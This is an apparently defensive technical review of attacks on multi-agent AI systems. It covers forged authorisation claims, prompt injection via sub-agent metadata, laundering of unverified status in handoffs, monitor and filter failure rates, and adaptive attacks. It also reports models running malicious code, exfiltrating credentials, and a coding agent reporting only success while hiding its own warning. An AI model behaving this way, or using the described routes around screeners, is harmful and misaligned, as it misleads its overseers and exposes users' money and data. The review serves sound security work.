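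Some failures may also occur after the model has detected the danger. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns from Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. Ye and colleagues regard prompt injection as a failure of perception. These cases are consistent with that view, because a model can describe a passage as risky while still representing it as the user's words. But they mean that a builder should not treat a model's written warning as a sign that it will stop.

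Probes of this kind also need access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has that access, but one that pays for a hosted model usually does not.

### Users who claim to be the developer

A model can correctly identify a message as coming from the user and still accept what the user claims about themselves. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested this with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 by having a user claim, without proof, to be one of the model's developers. All five declined to accept the claim.

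The user then asked each model to test the claim with questions. Claude refused on the grounds that it had no reliable record to compare the answers with. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The answers drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and nothing outside the conversation confirmed who the user was. Abbas and Xu call this self-issued authentication because the same model set the test, judged the answers and announced the result.

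The study distinguishes accepting a false identity from granting more access. Qwen and Mistral told the user that the new status unlocked no tools, private information or relaxed rules. Llama claimed to see details of its own hidden configuration, but still refused to give out server names, keys or passwords. Some of the details it gave did not match the computer it was running on. The evidence on access is weaker for Qwen and Mistral than for Llama because it consists of their own descriptions of what they would do. The study reports one outcome for each model, so it cannot show how often any of them would make the mistake.

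In a single chatbot, a false belief about the user may do no harm if the model has nothing to give away. In a relay, one agent forms the belief and another can act on it. The shop's front-desk agent cannot pay refunds, so no money moves when it wrongly decides that a customer is a manager. But it may then tell the payments agent that it has verified the manager's identity, so the customer doesn't have to forge that claim. The payments agent has not seen the questions and answers behind the claim, and a correct record of the sender would show only that the shop's own agent wrote the message.

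Abbas and Xu did not observe this transfer, but they say it would make the false belief dangerous. It could happen, for example, if software saved a model's summary of the user's status and later treated it as established. They propose letting only an outside login system set or change a user's identity, whatever the model has concluded.

Granting more access is the more direct failure, and it matters most in the payments agent, which has the refund tool. The front-desk agent has no access to grant, so a builder who tests only for this failure could judge that agent safe and miss the false statement it passes on.

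The models' firm initial refusals seem to contradict Hu's results, in which a bare claim of authorisation changed many decisions, but the different questions may explain this. Abbas and Xu's user asked whether the model could verify the claim, which drew attention to the missing proof. Hu asked monitors whether to approve an action, and the claim was just one line in the accompanying note. A refund request is closer to Hu's set-up, because the customer wants a decision about the money and has no reason to ask whether the agent can check the approval.

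### How far to rely on the model

The case for relying on training is that simple forgeries now usually fail. In Ye and colleagues' tests with agents, standard injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. This resistance comes with the model, and it will stop many people who try a false claim once and give up.

Ye and colleagues argue that models achieve such results mainly by memorising what attacks look like. If so, each new kind of attack needs new training, and the model will tend to treat honest requests that resemble attacks as suspect. This would soon be a problem for a shop, since an honest customer and a dishonest one may ask for a refund in the same words. Guo and colleagues' results count somewhat against this view. After training on simple tasks about PINs and formats, their model did better against unfamiliar attacks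 in other settings, and its rate of needless refusals on an outside test barely changed. This suggests that the model learned more than particular attacks, but it doesn't show that the model identifies roles correctly. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how the model identifies roles or only adds patterns for it to recognise.

Even on the favourable view, training doesn't guarantee an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. If the trained GPT-5-Mini's rate of 0.4% per attempt carried over to the shop, 1,000 dishonest requests would produce about four wrongful refunds, or $480, which the shop could absorb. But that rate is an average over many different attempts, and it stops predicting losses once someone finds wording that works and shares it, as people did with the instructions for taking over Instagram accounts. A low rate is also inadequate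 protection where one success is enough to cause serious harm, as it was for the Supabase agent that could read every table.

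## What is lost when one agent passes a request to another

The customer who wants $120 deals only with the front-desk agent, so the payments agent has only what the front-desk agent sends it. Whether the front-desk agent copies the customer's words or summarises them, an unchecked claim may reach the payments agent as an established fact.

If the front-desk agent copies the customer's claim that a manager approved the refund, the wording is accurate, but the claim now seems to come from the shop. The front-desk agent could add a note that nobody has checked the approval, but if another model shortens the message before the payments agent reads it, the shorter version may keep the claim and drop the note. The payments agent then reads much the same message as it would have without the note.

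*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a general definition that fits both cases. A claim with weak support crosses a boundary, such as a tool call or another model, and is then treated as strongly supported, although nobody has added evidence or reasoning.

### Copying a claim under a trusted name

A model may refuse a command from one source and accept it from another. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a computer's terminal and tried to make each one run a harmful program. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Seventeen models were vulnerable when the user gave the command, 15 when a retrieved document contained it, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Three models recognised the command in the document as malicious and refused it, but ran it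 when it came from another agent.

The comparison changed more than the sender's name, because the second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it received the command without the surrounding text. The results therefore show that a model's refusals may not protect a system when the model receives requests through another agent, but they do not show how much of the difference came from trust in the sender.

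### Reports from sub-agents

The shop's request travels in one direction, from the front desk to payments. Many systems instead have a coordinator, an agent that splits up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and uses their reports to choose the next step. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov showed in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) that an outsider can steer such a system through those reports.

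Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content a sub-agent went to fetch, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. The coordinator uses the metadata to plan its next steps. In their attack, a web page or file contains text that looks like metadata. The sub-agent passes this text on as if it were genuine, and the coordinator responds by calling another sub-agent that can run code. The researchers call the sub-agents confused deputies because they make an outsider's request look like the output of a trusted part of the system.

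Researchers tested five configurations of three open-source frameworks, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. A malicious web page got the system to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the configuration. Standard prompt injections almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request arrived through a sub-agent. The coordinator cannot simply ignore error reports from sub-agents, since responding to errors is much of what makes these systems useful.

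Warnings also failed to reach the coordinator. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but reported only success. The coordinator then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

Newer models resist better than these older ones when they read the hostile text themselves. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 in a system where one sub-agent queried a staff database and another sent email. Four of the five leaked private data at least once. When Claude Sonnet 4 filled all the roles, it withstood every attempt to have the data emailed out. But when the researchers kept it as coordinator and used the weaker GPT-4.1-mini for the sub-agents, an attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 user queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the coordinator.

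*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found the same pattern in later models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected hostile content from a peer agent but accepted the same content from a sub-agent. With Opus 4.6 as coordinator, the outcome was harmful in 148 of 180 trials when the sub-agent was the small open model gpt-oss-20b, in 98 when it was GPT-4o-mini, and in 4 when it was another copy of Opus 4.6. The Opus sub-agent probably stopped most of the content before it reached the coordinator. In a separate test of Claude Opus 5 with a corrupted worker agent, the system gave wrong results in 95.3% of 150 trials, but in none when a verifier supplied the original source.

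These results suggest that a shop would be saving money in the wrong place if it used a cheaper, weaker model to talk to customers, where most of the conversations take place, and kept the strong one for payments, because the strong model would judge each request from the weak model's account of it. Having the payments agent ask the customer-facing agent whether a manager really approved wouldn't help either. The customer-facing agent has only the customer's word, and its answer would arrive as a sub-agent's report, which Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted more readily than a message from a peer.

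### Losing the note that nobody checked

When one agent summarises a request for another, the summary can keep a claim of authorisation but omit that nobody verified it. Hu studied this failure and calls it verification-status laundering. It can happen without an attacker tampering with the handoff.

The main experiment used 40 handwritten actions that would be proper with real authorisation and risky without it, such as a $480 refund to a customer described in a support ticket. Hu tested four kinds of note: one with no claim, one with a bare claim, one with a claim marked as verified, and one that attributed the claim to another agent and marked it as unverified, as a faithful handoff would.

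The status-loss effect is the approval rate for the bare claim minus the approval rate for the claim marked unverified:

Δ_status = p_lost − p_visible

For the open-weight monitors, the approval rate is the average probability the model assigns to approving. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, it is the share of approvals among five sampled answers.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified | Status-loss effect |
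|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% | 55 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% | 89 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 98.5% | 100% | 92.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 99.5% | 100% | 51.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |

On the first four monitors, the mark worked as a warning, making approval less likely than when the note didn't mention authorisation. Removing the mark brought approval close to the level for a verified claim. A small status-loss effect doesn't show that a monitor is safe, because Qwen2.5-3B had almost none and still approved nearly everything when the note mentioned authorisation, even if the note also said that nobody had verified it.

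The wording of the note also mattered. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions when the note labeled the claim only as reported by the requester, but 16% when the note labeled it unverified. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three monitors Hu tested it on. A front-desk agent that writes "the customer says a manager approved this" identifies the source accurately, but a monitor like Qwen2.5-14B would probably still approve the refund.

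#### How often the note disappears

Hu had five small models summarise messages that contained a claim marked as unverified. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, judged whether 60 of the summaries kept the meaning of the mark, even in other words. They found that 10% to 13% of the summaries had lost it completely, mostly those by the smallest model. Models that compressed messages into short memory notes lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its memory notes, which suggests that the loss came more from the instruction to compress than from any weakness in the model.

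Hu then joined the steps into a pipeline, in which a summariser and a memory compressor processed each note before a monitor read it. With the mark intact, the three monitors approved 0% to 5% of the risky actions. They approved 57% to 81% after the notes had passed through the pipeline.

The pipeline's 1.5-billion-parameter summariser often dropped the mark, so Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B and retested two of the monitors. The wording of the mark then survived 98% of the time, up from 59%, but the monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The new summariser typically wrote in the main clause that the action was authorised and within policy, then added a separate remark at the end that verification was not available. A builder who checks only whether handoffs still mention verification would count these summaries as successes.

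#### What the note costs honest customers

Keeping the mark also leads models to reject more harmless requests. Hu tested 16 of these, such as sending a receipt to a customer who had completed a purchase. When the claim of authorisation carried the mark, Llama-3.1-8B's approval of these requests fell from 70% to 40%. In the pipeline experiment, the three monitors rejected between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests with the mark intact. They rejected none after the summariser and memory compressor had processed the requests, so a shop that looked only at complaints would conclude that the lossy pipeline worked better.

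The monitors could not check whether the authorisation was real, so they could only approve or refuse. A payments agent that can send an unverified claim to a manager doesn't have to choose between paying a liar and refusing an honest customer, though an honest customer will have to wait while the manager checks.

Telling the monitor that only verified authorisation counts did not reliably fix the problem either. The instruction removed the status-loss effect on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but increased it on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It also made Llama-3.1-8B reject many harmless requests whose authorisation the note described as verified.

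#### How far the figures carry over

Most of the monitors are small open-weight models, and Hu wrote the 40 risky actions by hand to be close calls. The effect was weaker on an outside benchmark, ATBench, where removing the word "unverified" raised average approval of 250 unsafe tool requests from 63% to 73.5%. But the shorter note in this test still said that a supervisor had reported the authorisation, so it lost less than the notes in the main experiment. The results show that losing the status can change a decision, but not how often a larger model in a real shop would pay.

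### When a requirement becomes a remark

A handoff can also keep the fact that approval is missing but lose the rule that the action must wait for it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on newer models in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In each task, a reviewing agent correctly identified a step that had to come first, such as a security review before the company shared a document. A model then wrote a handoff, and a third agent chose an action based on it without seeing the full policy.

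When the handoff included the requirement explicitly, the acting agent never took a forbidden action. When it left the unresolved approval for the next agent to handle, 77% of handoffs weakened or lost the requirement, and the agent took a forbidden action in 61% of cases. Repeated shortening damaged 97% of handoffs but led to a forbidden action in only 32%. An agent can therefore avoid a forbidden action even after a bad handoff, and a test that checks only the final action will miss the damage in those cases.

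The models differed widely in how often they took forbidden actions. Averaged over all conditions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took one in 43% of cases without extended reasoning and 58% with it. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-5.4 took one in 0% of cases without reasoning and 18% with it. Using a newer model or more reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid forbidden actions. But the design probably inflated the rates, because the handoffs came from conditions meant to weaken the requirement, and the acting agent was told to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats.

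Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four pieces of information: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In another test, adding only the order to stop also brought them to zero, while adding only what was missing left them at 73%. For the refund, "no manager's approval on file" may have little effect unless the handoff also includes an instruction not to pay until a manager approves.

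Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 2% or less, even when the handoff was not repaired. But this protects only the agent that is told to check, because the requirement is still missing from the handoff that other agents may read.

### What the handoff must carry

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a handoff as a transfer of responsibility that can hide the doubts behind a decision. It adds that a structured field can conceal uncertainty about whether its value is correct. If the refund tool's only field for approval is the approver's name, it has nowhere to record that nobody asked the manager. Together, the experiments suggest that the front desk's message to the payments agent should include more than the customer's wording.

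| Information | For the $120 refund |
|---|---|
| Who made the claim | The customer, in their own logged-in session |
| Whether anyone verified it | No |
| What is missing | A manager's approval |
| Who can supply it | A manager with authority over refunds |
| Whether the action must wait | Yes; do not pay yet |
| What to do meanwhile | Ask a manager, and tell the customer that the request is waiting |

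The message should also point to the original text, since a verifier with access to the source eliminated the errors in the test of Opus 5.

Putting this information in a structured format does not by itself preserve it. When Hu passed an unverified status through a summariser as a JSON field, Qwen2.5-7B kept it in more than 80% of summaries but Llama-3.1-8B in only 10%. When the status was in ordinary prose, Llama-3.1-8B kept it every time, more often than Qwen2.5-7B. The information has to be passed separately from the text that models rewrite.

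*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested research agents in which one step passes a written summary to the next. It used 100 sets of web pages, each with several pages repeating a fictional claim from one unreliable source. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak sourcing in 97 sets. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label of the sourcing to the summary reduced that to 3. The label worked as well in a fixed English sentence as in a JSON field, so the benefit came from passing it on without a model rewriting it.

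In the same experiment, Jiao and colleagues used a weaker model to assign the labels. The models that received them presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. In the shop, the verification status therefore has to come from a lookup in the list of approvals. If the front-desk agent fills it in from the conversation, a customer can forge the one field that the payments agent is supposed to rely on by persuading the front-desk agent to write "verified".

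## Filtering the text of requests

A customer may persuade the front-desk agent to write "verified", so a builder may want to stop the false claim before any agent reads it. A filter is software that inspects text passing through the system, or an action that an agent proposes, and blocks it, flags it or lets it pass. The builder can add one without retraining the model. Filters stop many crude injections, but a customer's lie may contain little that a filter can detect.

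### Kinds of filter and where they sit

The simplest filter is a pattern rule, which blocks text that contains a particular phrase or sequence of characters. It takes little compute but misses the same attack when it is reworded. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google uses such rules as stopgaps because it can deploy them faster than it can retrain a model.

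A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each message a score, and the software blocks messages that score above a threshold chosen by the builder. The classifier can check the customer's message before the agent receives it, or check each document and web page that the agent's tools retrieve. Microsoft's Prompt Shields product has a separate classifier for each job.

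The builder can also use a second language model as a judge, with written instructions about what to block. A judge can use more context than a small classifier, but it is slower, costs more and may be misled by the text it reads.

A format check is ordinary code that runs between two agents. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass only named fields, with fixed types or a fixed list of values, because this removes the free text in which an attacker could hide an instruction. The shop could require the front-desk agent to send an order number, an amount and a yes or no for approval. A planted instruction would not fit into those fields, but the format check would still accept a false "yes".

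The builder can also screen the tool call the agent is about to make. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a screening model that never receives the raw text of retrieved pages or documents, so instructions planted there cannot reach it directly. It checks whether the assistant's role permits the tool, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and revises the call once. The software then runs the revised call without screening it again.

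### What the large companies run

According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Microsoft's email protection now treats messages containing prompt injections as high-confidence phishing and keeps them out of users' mailboxes, where the Copilot assistant might otherwise read them. Microsoft 365 Copilot also runs injection classifiers at several layers and requires a person to start or approve privileged actions, such as sending an email.

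Customers can also build their own agents in Copilot Studio. Microsoft (2026) said in January that the software can send each planned action to the company's Defender security service before running it, along with the action's parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the action. A preview version for coding agents on employees' computers scans the user's prompt, the proposed tool call and the tool's response.

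Google's office suite, Workspace, combines fixed rules, trained classifiers and language models instructed to detect attacks. The fixed rules restrict which tools an agent may use in sequence, clean up web addresses and ask users to confirm some actions. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them and retrains the classifiers on the results. Gavish gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

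OpenAI is more sceptical about filtering incoming text. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks. ChatGPT relies first on the model's training to refuse them. Another check, Safe Url, detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. OpenAI still recommends input filters to developers as a first layer of protection.

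Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two filters in the company's coding agent. One scans tool results and adds a warning when it detects a likely injection. The other is a second model that screens riskier actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results so that planted text cannot reach the screener, and withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the screener to make a bad decision.

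Anthropic also screens handoffs between agents. A sub-agent receives the coordinator's instruction as if it were the user's message, so a screener watching only the sub-agent would treat any task as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the coordinator delegates it and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back. In the shop, the first check would happen when the front desk passes a task to payments, while the customer's original request is still available.

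### Why a forged approval looks ordinary

Honest customers may write "my manager approved this" every day, and a dishonest one can send the same words. A classifier could learn that some phrasings are more common in fraud, but it must give identical messages the same score. The shop can tell the true claims from the false ones only by checking its list of approvals.

OpenAI compares filtering requests to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It gives the example of a customer who claims that a refund never arrived. The company advises limiting what a support agent can do, on the assumption that customers will sometimes mislead it.

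Screening the tool call has the same limitation. The payments agent's role includes paying refunds, and the customer requested this $120 refund. If the shop's instructions also require a manager's approval, Ying and colleagues' screening model would have to judge from the conversation whether it was given, unless the builder connected the model to the list of approvals.

Anthropic's screener treats the user's messages as the source of authority. This makes sense for a coding agent working on the user's own files, but the shop's user may be the one lying. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 that exposed this weakness. A researcher tricked an employee into running Claude Code with a pasted prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic concluded that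 a classifier has nothing anomalous to detect when the user types the instruction.

The screener also sometimes misjudges how far a genuine approval extends. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but accepted what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence". For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the screener treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the screener's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm. In the shop, the screener could similarly treat a manager's real approval for one refund as approval for another.

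### How many alarms are real

A filter that detects most attacks can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest requests are far more common than hostile ones. Suppose a large shop receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter detects 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 2.3% of the honest ones. The filter catches 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also flags about 2,300 honest requests, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are real.

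For N requests, of which h are hostile, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the calculation is:

Share of alarms that are real = dh / (dh + f(N − h))

At the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. The share of hostile requests matters just as much. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were hostile, 28% of the same filter's alarms would be real. Few builders will know in advance what share of requests will be hostile.

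Raising the filter's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Anthropic's screener, for example, has a fast first stage instructed to err towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The table applies Anthropic's published error rates to the same illustrative day.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
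|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% | 93 | 7 | About 8,490 | 1.1% |
| The illustrative filter | 90% | 2.3% | 90 | 10 | About 2,300 | 3.8% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | 17 | About 400 | 17% |

Using both stages instead of the first alone would spare about 8,100 honest customers a delay each day but let through about ten more attacks. If each attack cost $120, the shop would lose about $1,200 more a day, which it might accept to avoid the delays. A company that resets passwords might choose differently.

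The second stage reasons about each case, so its lower false-alarm rate doesn't come from a different threshold alone. Anthropic's rates also come from coding agents, and measure how well the screener catches agents that exceed what the user wanted rather than how well it catches fraudulent requests. The 83% detection rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

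The illustrative filter produces about 25 false alarms for each real one, so sending every alarm to a person would be expensive, and the person might stop paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's screener would have blocked 89% of those commands, so a person is not necessarily the better filter.

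When Anthropic's screener blocks an action, the coding agent can usually find a safer way to finish the task. But an honest customer whose request is automatically blocked has no other way to get the refund, so the shop would need an appeal process for false alarms.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The detection rate in the illustration is fixed at 90%, but real attackers can learn what gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attempts in response to it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences added instructions or markers to the prompt, three trained the model to resist attacks, four used filters, and two relied on a test hidden from the attacker.

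The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the prompting defences, the rate rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Two of the 12 defences were designed against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model, and these failed at similar rates.

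The researchers tested all four filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Filter | Useful tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Median attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
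| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard barely affected useful work but stopped few attacks. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and did best against adaptive ones, but the agent completed only about half as many useful tasks. Ying and colleagues also tested the Protect AI detector on AgentDojo and found a similar drop, with completion of harmless tasks falling from 85% to 40%.

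The results also depended on the model. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even without a filter, so the fixed test could not show whether a filter helped. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 49% of the time with PIGuard.

These attackers had advantages that a customer would lack. The automated attack could see each filter's decision and confidence score, and it had up to 800 attempts. But people succeeded without knowing which defences were in place. In a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that were also given to the automated attack. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. The high rates therefore show what determined attackers can eventually do, not how likely an ordinary dishonest customer is to succeed on the first try.

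Many of the successful attacks did not look hostile, and some read like routine notes about company procedure. Nasr and colleagues point out that a filter could not flag such text without also flagging harmless text more often. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

### Later evaluations

Reported attack success rates are much lower for newer systems, especially those that screen actions as well as text. Ying and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.65% for AgentVisor, with a loss of only 1.45% in useful work. But they used seven fixed styles of attack, so AgentVisor has not been through the kind of test that the earlier defences failed.

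Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives results for its browser agent against attacks from professional testers. With Claude Opus 4.5, filtering web content lowered the attacks' success rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With the newer Opus 5, the rate was 3.8% without filters and zero with newer text filters and the action screener. Most of the drop from 17.6% to zero therefore came from the change of model. The figures don't separate the effect of the newer text filters from that of the action screener.

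Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude Code's auto mode in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions looked like normal setup. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger later that month published an attack from outside the test set that worked in three of five runs against Opus 5.

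A test of ambiguous permissions gave less favourable results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The researchers varied how clearly the user had specified the task, so these rates may not reflect everyday use. But the refund problem is more like deciding whether a vague permission covers a particular action than like spotting an injected command.

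### Using a filter in the shop

The shop should still use a filter if it is cheap and blocks few honest requests. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors to stop simple attacks, and the shop will probably receive many of these once an attack starts circulating. A pattern rule can block a known attack the same day, while the builder works on a lasting fix.

A filter can also help investigators. When Defender blocks an action in Copilot Studio, it alerts the customer's security staff. Before Microsoft connected its Copilot assistant to Defender, the assistant blocked attacks without telling them, as Microsoft acknowledged when it made the connection. Defender's preview for coding agents has an audit mode, which records suspicious activity without blocking it. Microsoft recommends starting in that mode to check how accurate the detections are. In audit mode, the illustrative filter's 2,300 daily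 false alarms would take up investigators' time but not delay customers.

Several alarms from one account are stronger evidence than one. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer who made three requests would trigger three alarms only about once in 80,000 cases. They are not independent, because a customer whose wording triggers the filter once may well use similar wording again. Still, the adaptive attacks in the table typically needed 21 to 46 attempts to get past a filter, and the shop could look for that many attempts from one account. But an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, and a customer who tells one plausible lie may trigger no alarm.

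The front-desk agent should therefore not tell the payments agent that a request has been "checked" just because it passed a filter. The payments agent could take this to mean that a manager approved the refund.

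## Labelling where text came from

A filter can check only the wording of a request, but the shop's software can also identify which account sent it. A source label keeps that information attached to the text. The software, not the text's author, sets the label, which identifies who wrote the text and whether anyone verified this. The label cannot show that a manager approved the $120 refund, but it can keep the payments agent from treating the customer's claim as the shop's own record.

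### How a label stays out of the author's reach

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes the method in three steps: label every piece of data the agent takes in, carry those labels to whatever the agent derives from it, and check the labels before the agent acts.

In the shop, labelling begins at login. The website identifies the account from the customer's session, so when a message arrives, its software can store the text in one field and a label in another. The label contains the account and a note that the login was valid. The customer can write only to the text field. If the customer writes that the message comes from the manager, the label still names the customer's account, and ordinary code can detect the false origin.

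The label then has to stay with the text as agents pass it on. When the front-desk agent writes to the payments agent, the software should label the new message as written by the front-desk agent and based on a customer's text. Naming only the front-desk agent would be accurate but would hide the customer's part. The front-desk agent must not set this label itself, for the same reason that it must not set the verification status.

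The refund tool's code can read the stored field that records a message's source, and nothing in the message can change that field. The model receives only a copy of the field, usually in a header above the message, and reads both as one stream of tokens. A customer can type lines that look like a header, so the builder has to tell the model which header to trust, and the model may not comply.

The label shows the payments agent that only the customer vouches for the false claim of approval, although it cannot prove the claim false. The label has to name the author, because "verified" alone would apply to both a logged-in customer and a logged-in manager.

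Spotlighting, an earlier technique that Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions. The mark does not identify who wrote the text, and it works only if the model acts on it. The prompting defences that adaptive attackers defeated in Nasr and colleagues' tests also relied on the model in this way. Spotlighting is now mainly of interest as a forerunner of labels that ordinary code can also read.

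### Where four runtimes lose the sender

Siu and colleagues audited the code of four open-source runtimes as it stood on 29 April 2026 and found that they lose the user's identity in different ways.

OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to control access to owner-only tools. It loads the same background files into the prompt regardless of who is writing. NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper for OpenClaw, adds a sandbox and a list of chats that may reach the agent, but doesn't change the prompt. In IronClaw, the component that passes messages to the model copies each message's text and role but not its sender. Siu and colleagues think a small change to that component would fix this.

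SecLawAI passes on a Telegram chat number and the sender's first name. Together these resemble a source label, but the number identifies a conversation rather than a person, and the sender can change the name at any time.

The audit also found no check in any of the four that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted the call.

### Giving the model the missing facts

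Repairing the runtimes would help only if models made good use of the information. SudoBench measures whether they do. Its 135 pairs of scenarios are set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff, and fall into three groups of 45. In one pair, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a memo, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. In one version, the software's header attributes the memo to the firm's head of strategy and marks the author as verified. In the other, it attributes the same memo to an outsider whom the software could not verify. The model should send the list only in the first version.

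The other two groups vary what the session is allowed to do rather than who wrote the text. For these groups, the software can supply a capability list, which sets out the actions the current session may take, such as reading one client's files.

Siu and colleagues define "joint pass" as the share of pairs in which a model gets both halves right. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Without the deciding field, a model that acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

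They ran ten models under four conditions and calculated a fifth, in which an ideal blocker stops every unauthorised call. These are the averages:

| What the model receives | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests refused | Joint pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither labels nor a capability list | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Source labels | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
| Capability list | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
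| Both | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Both, with the ideal blocker | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

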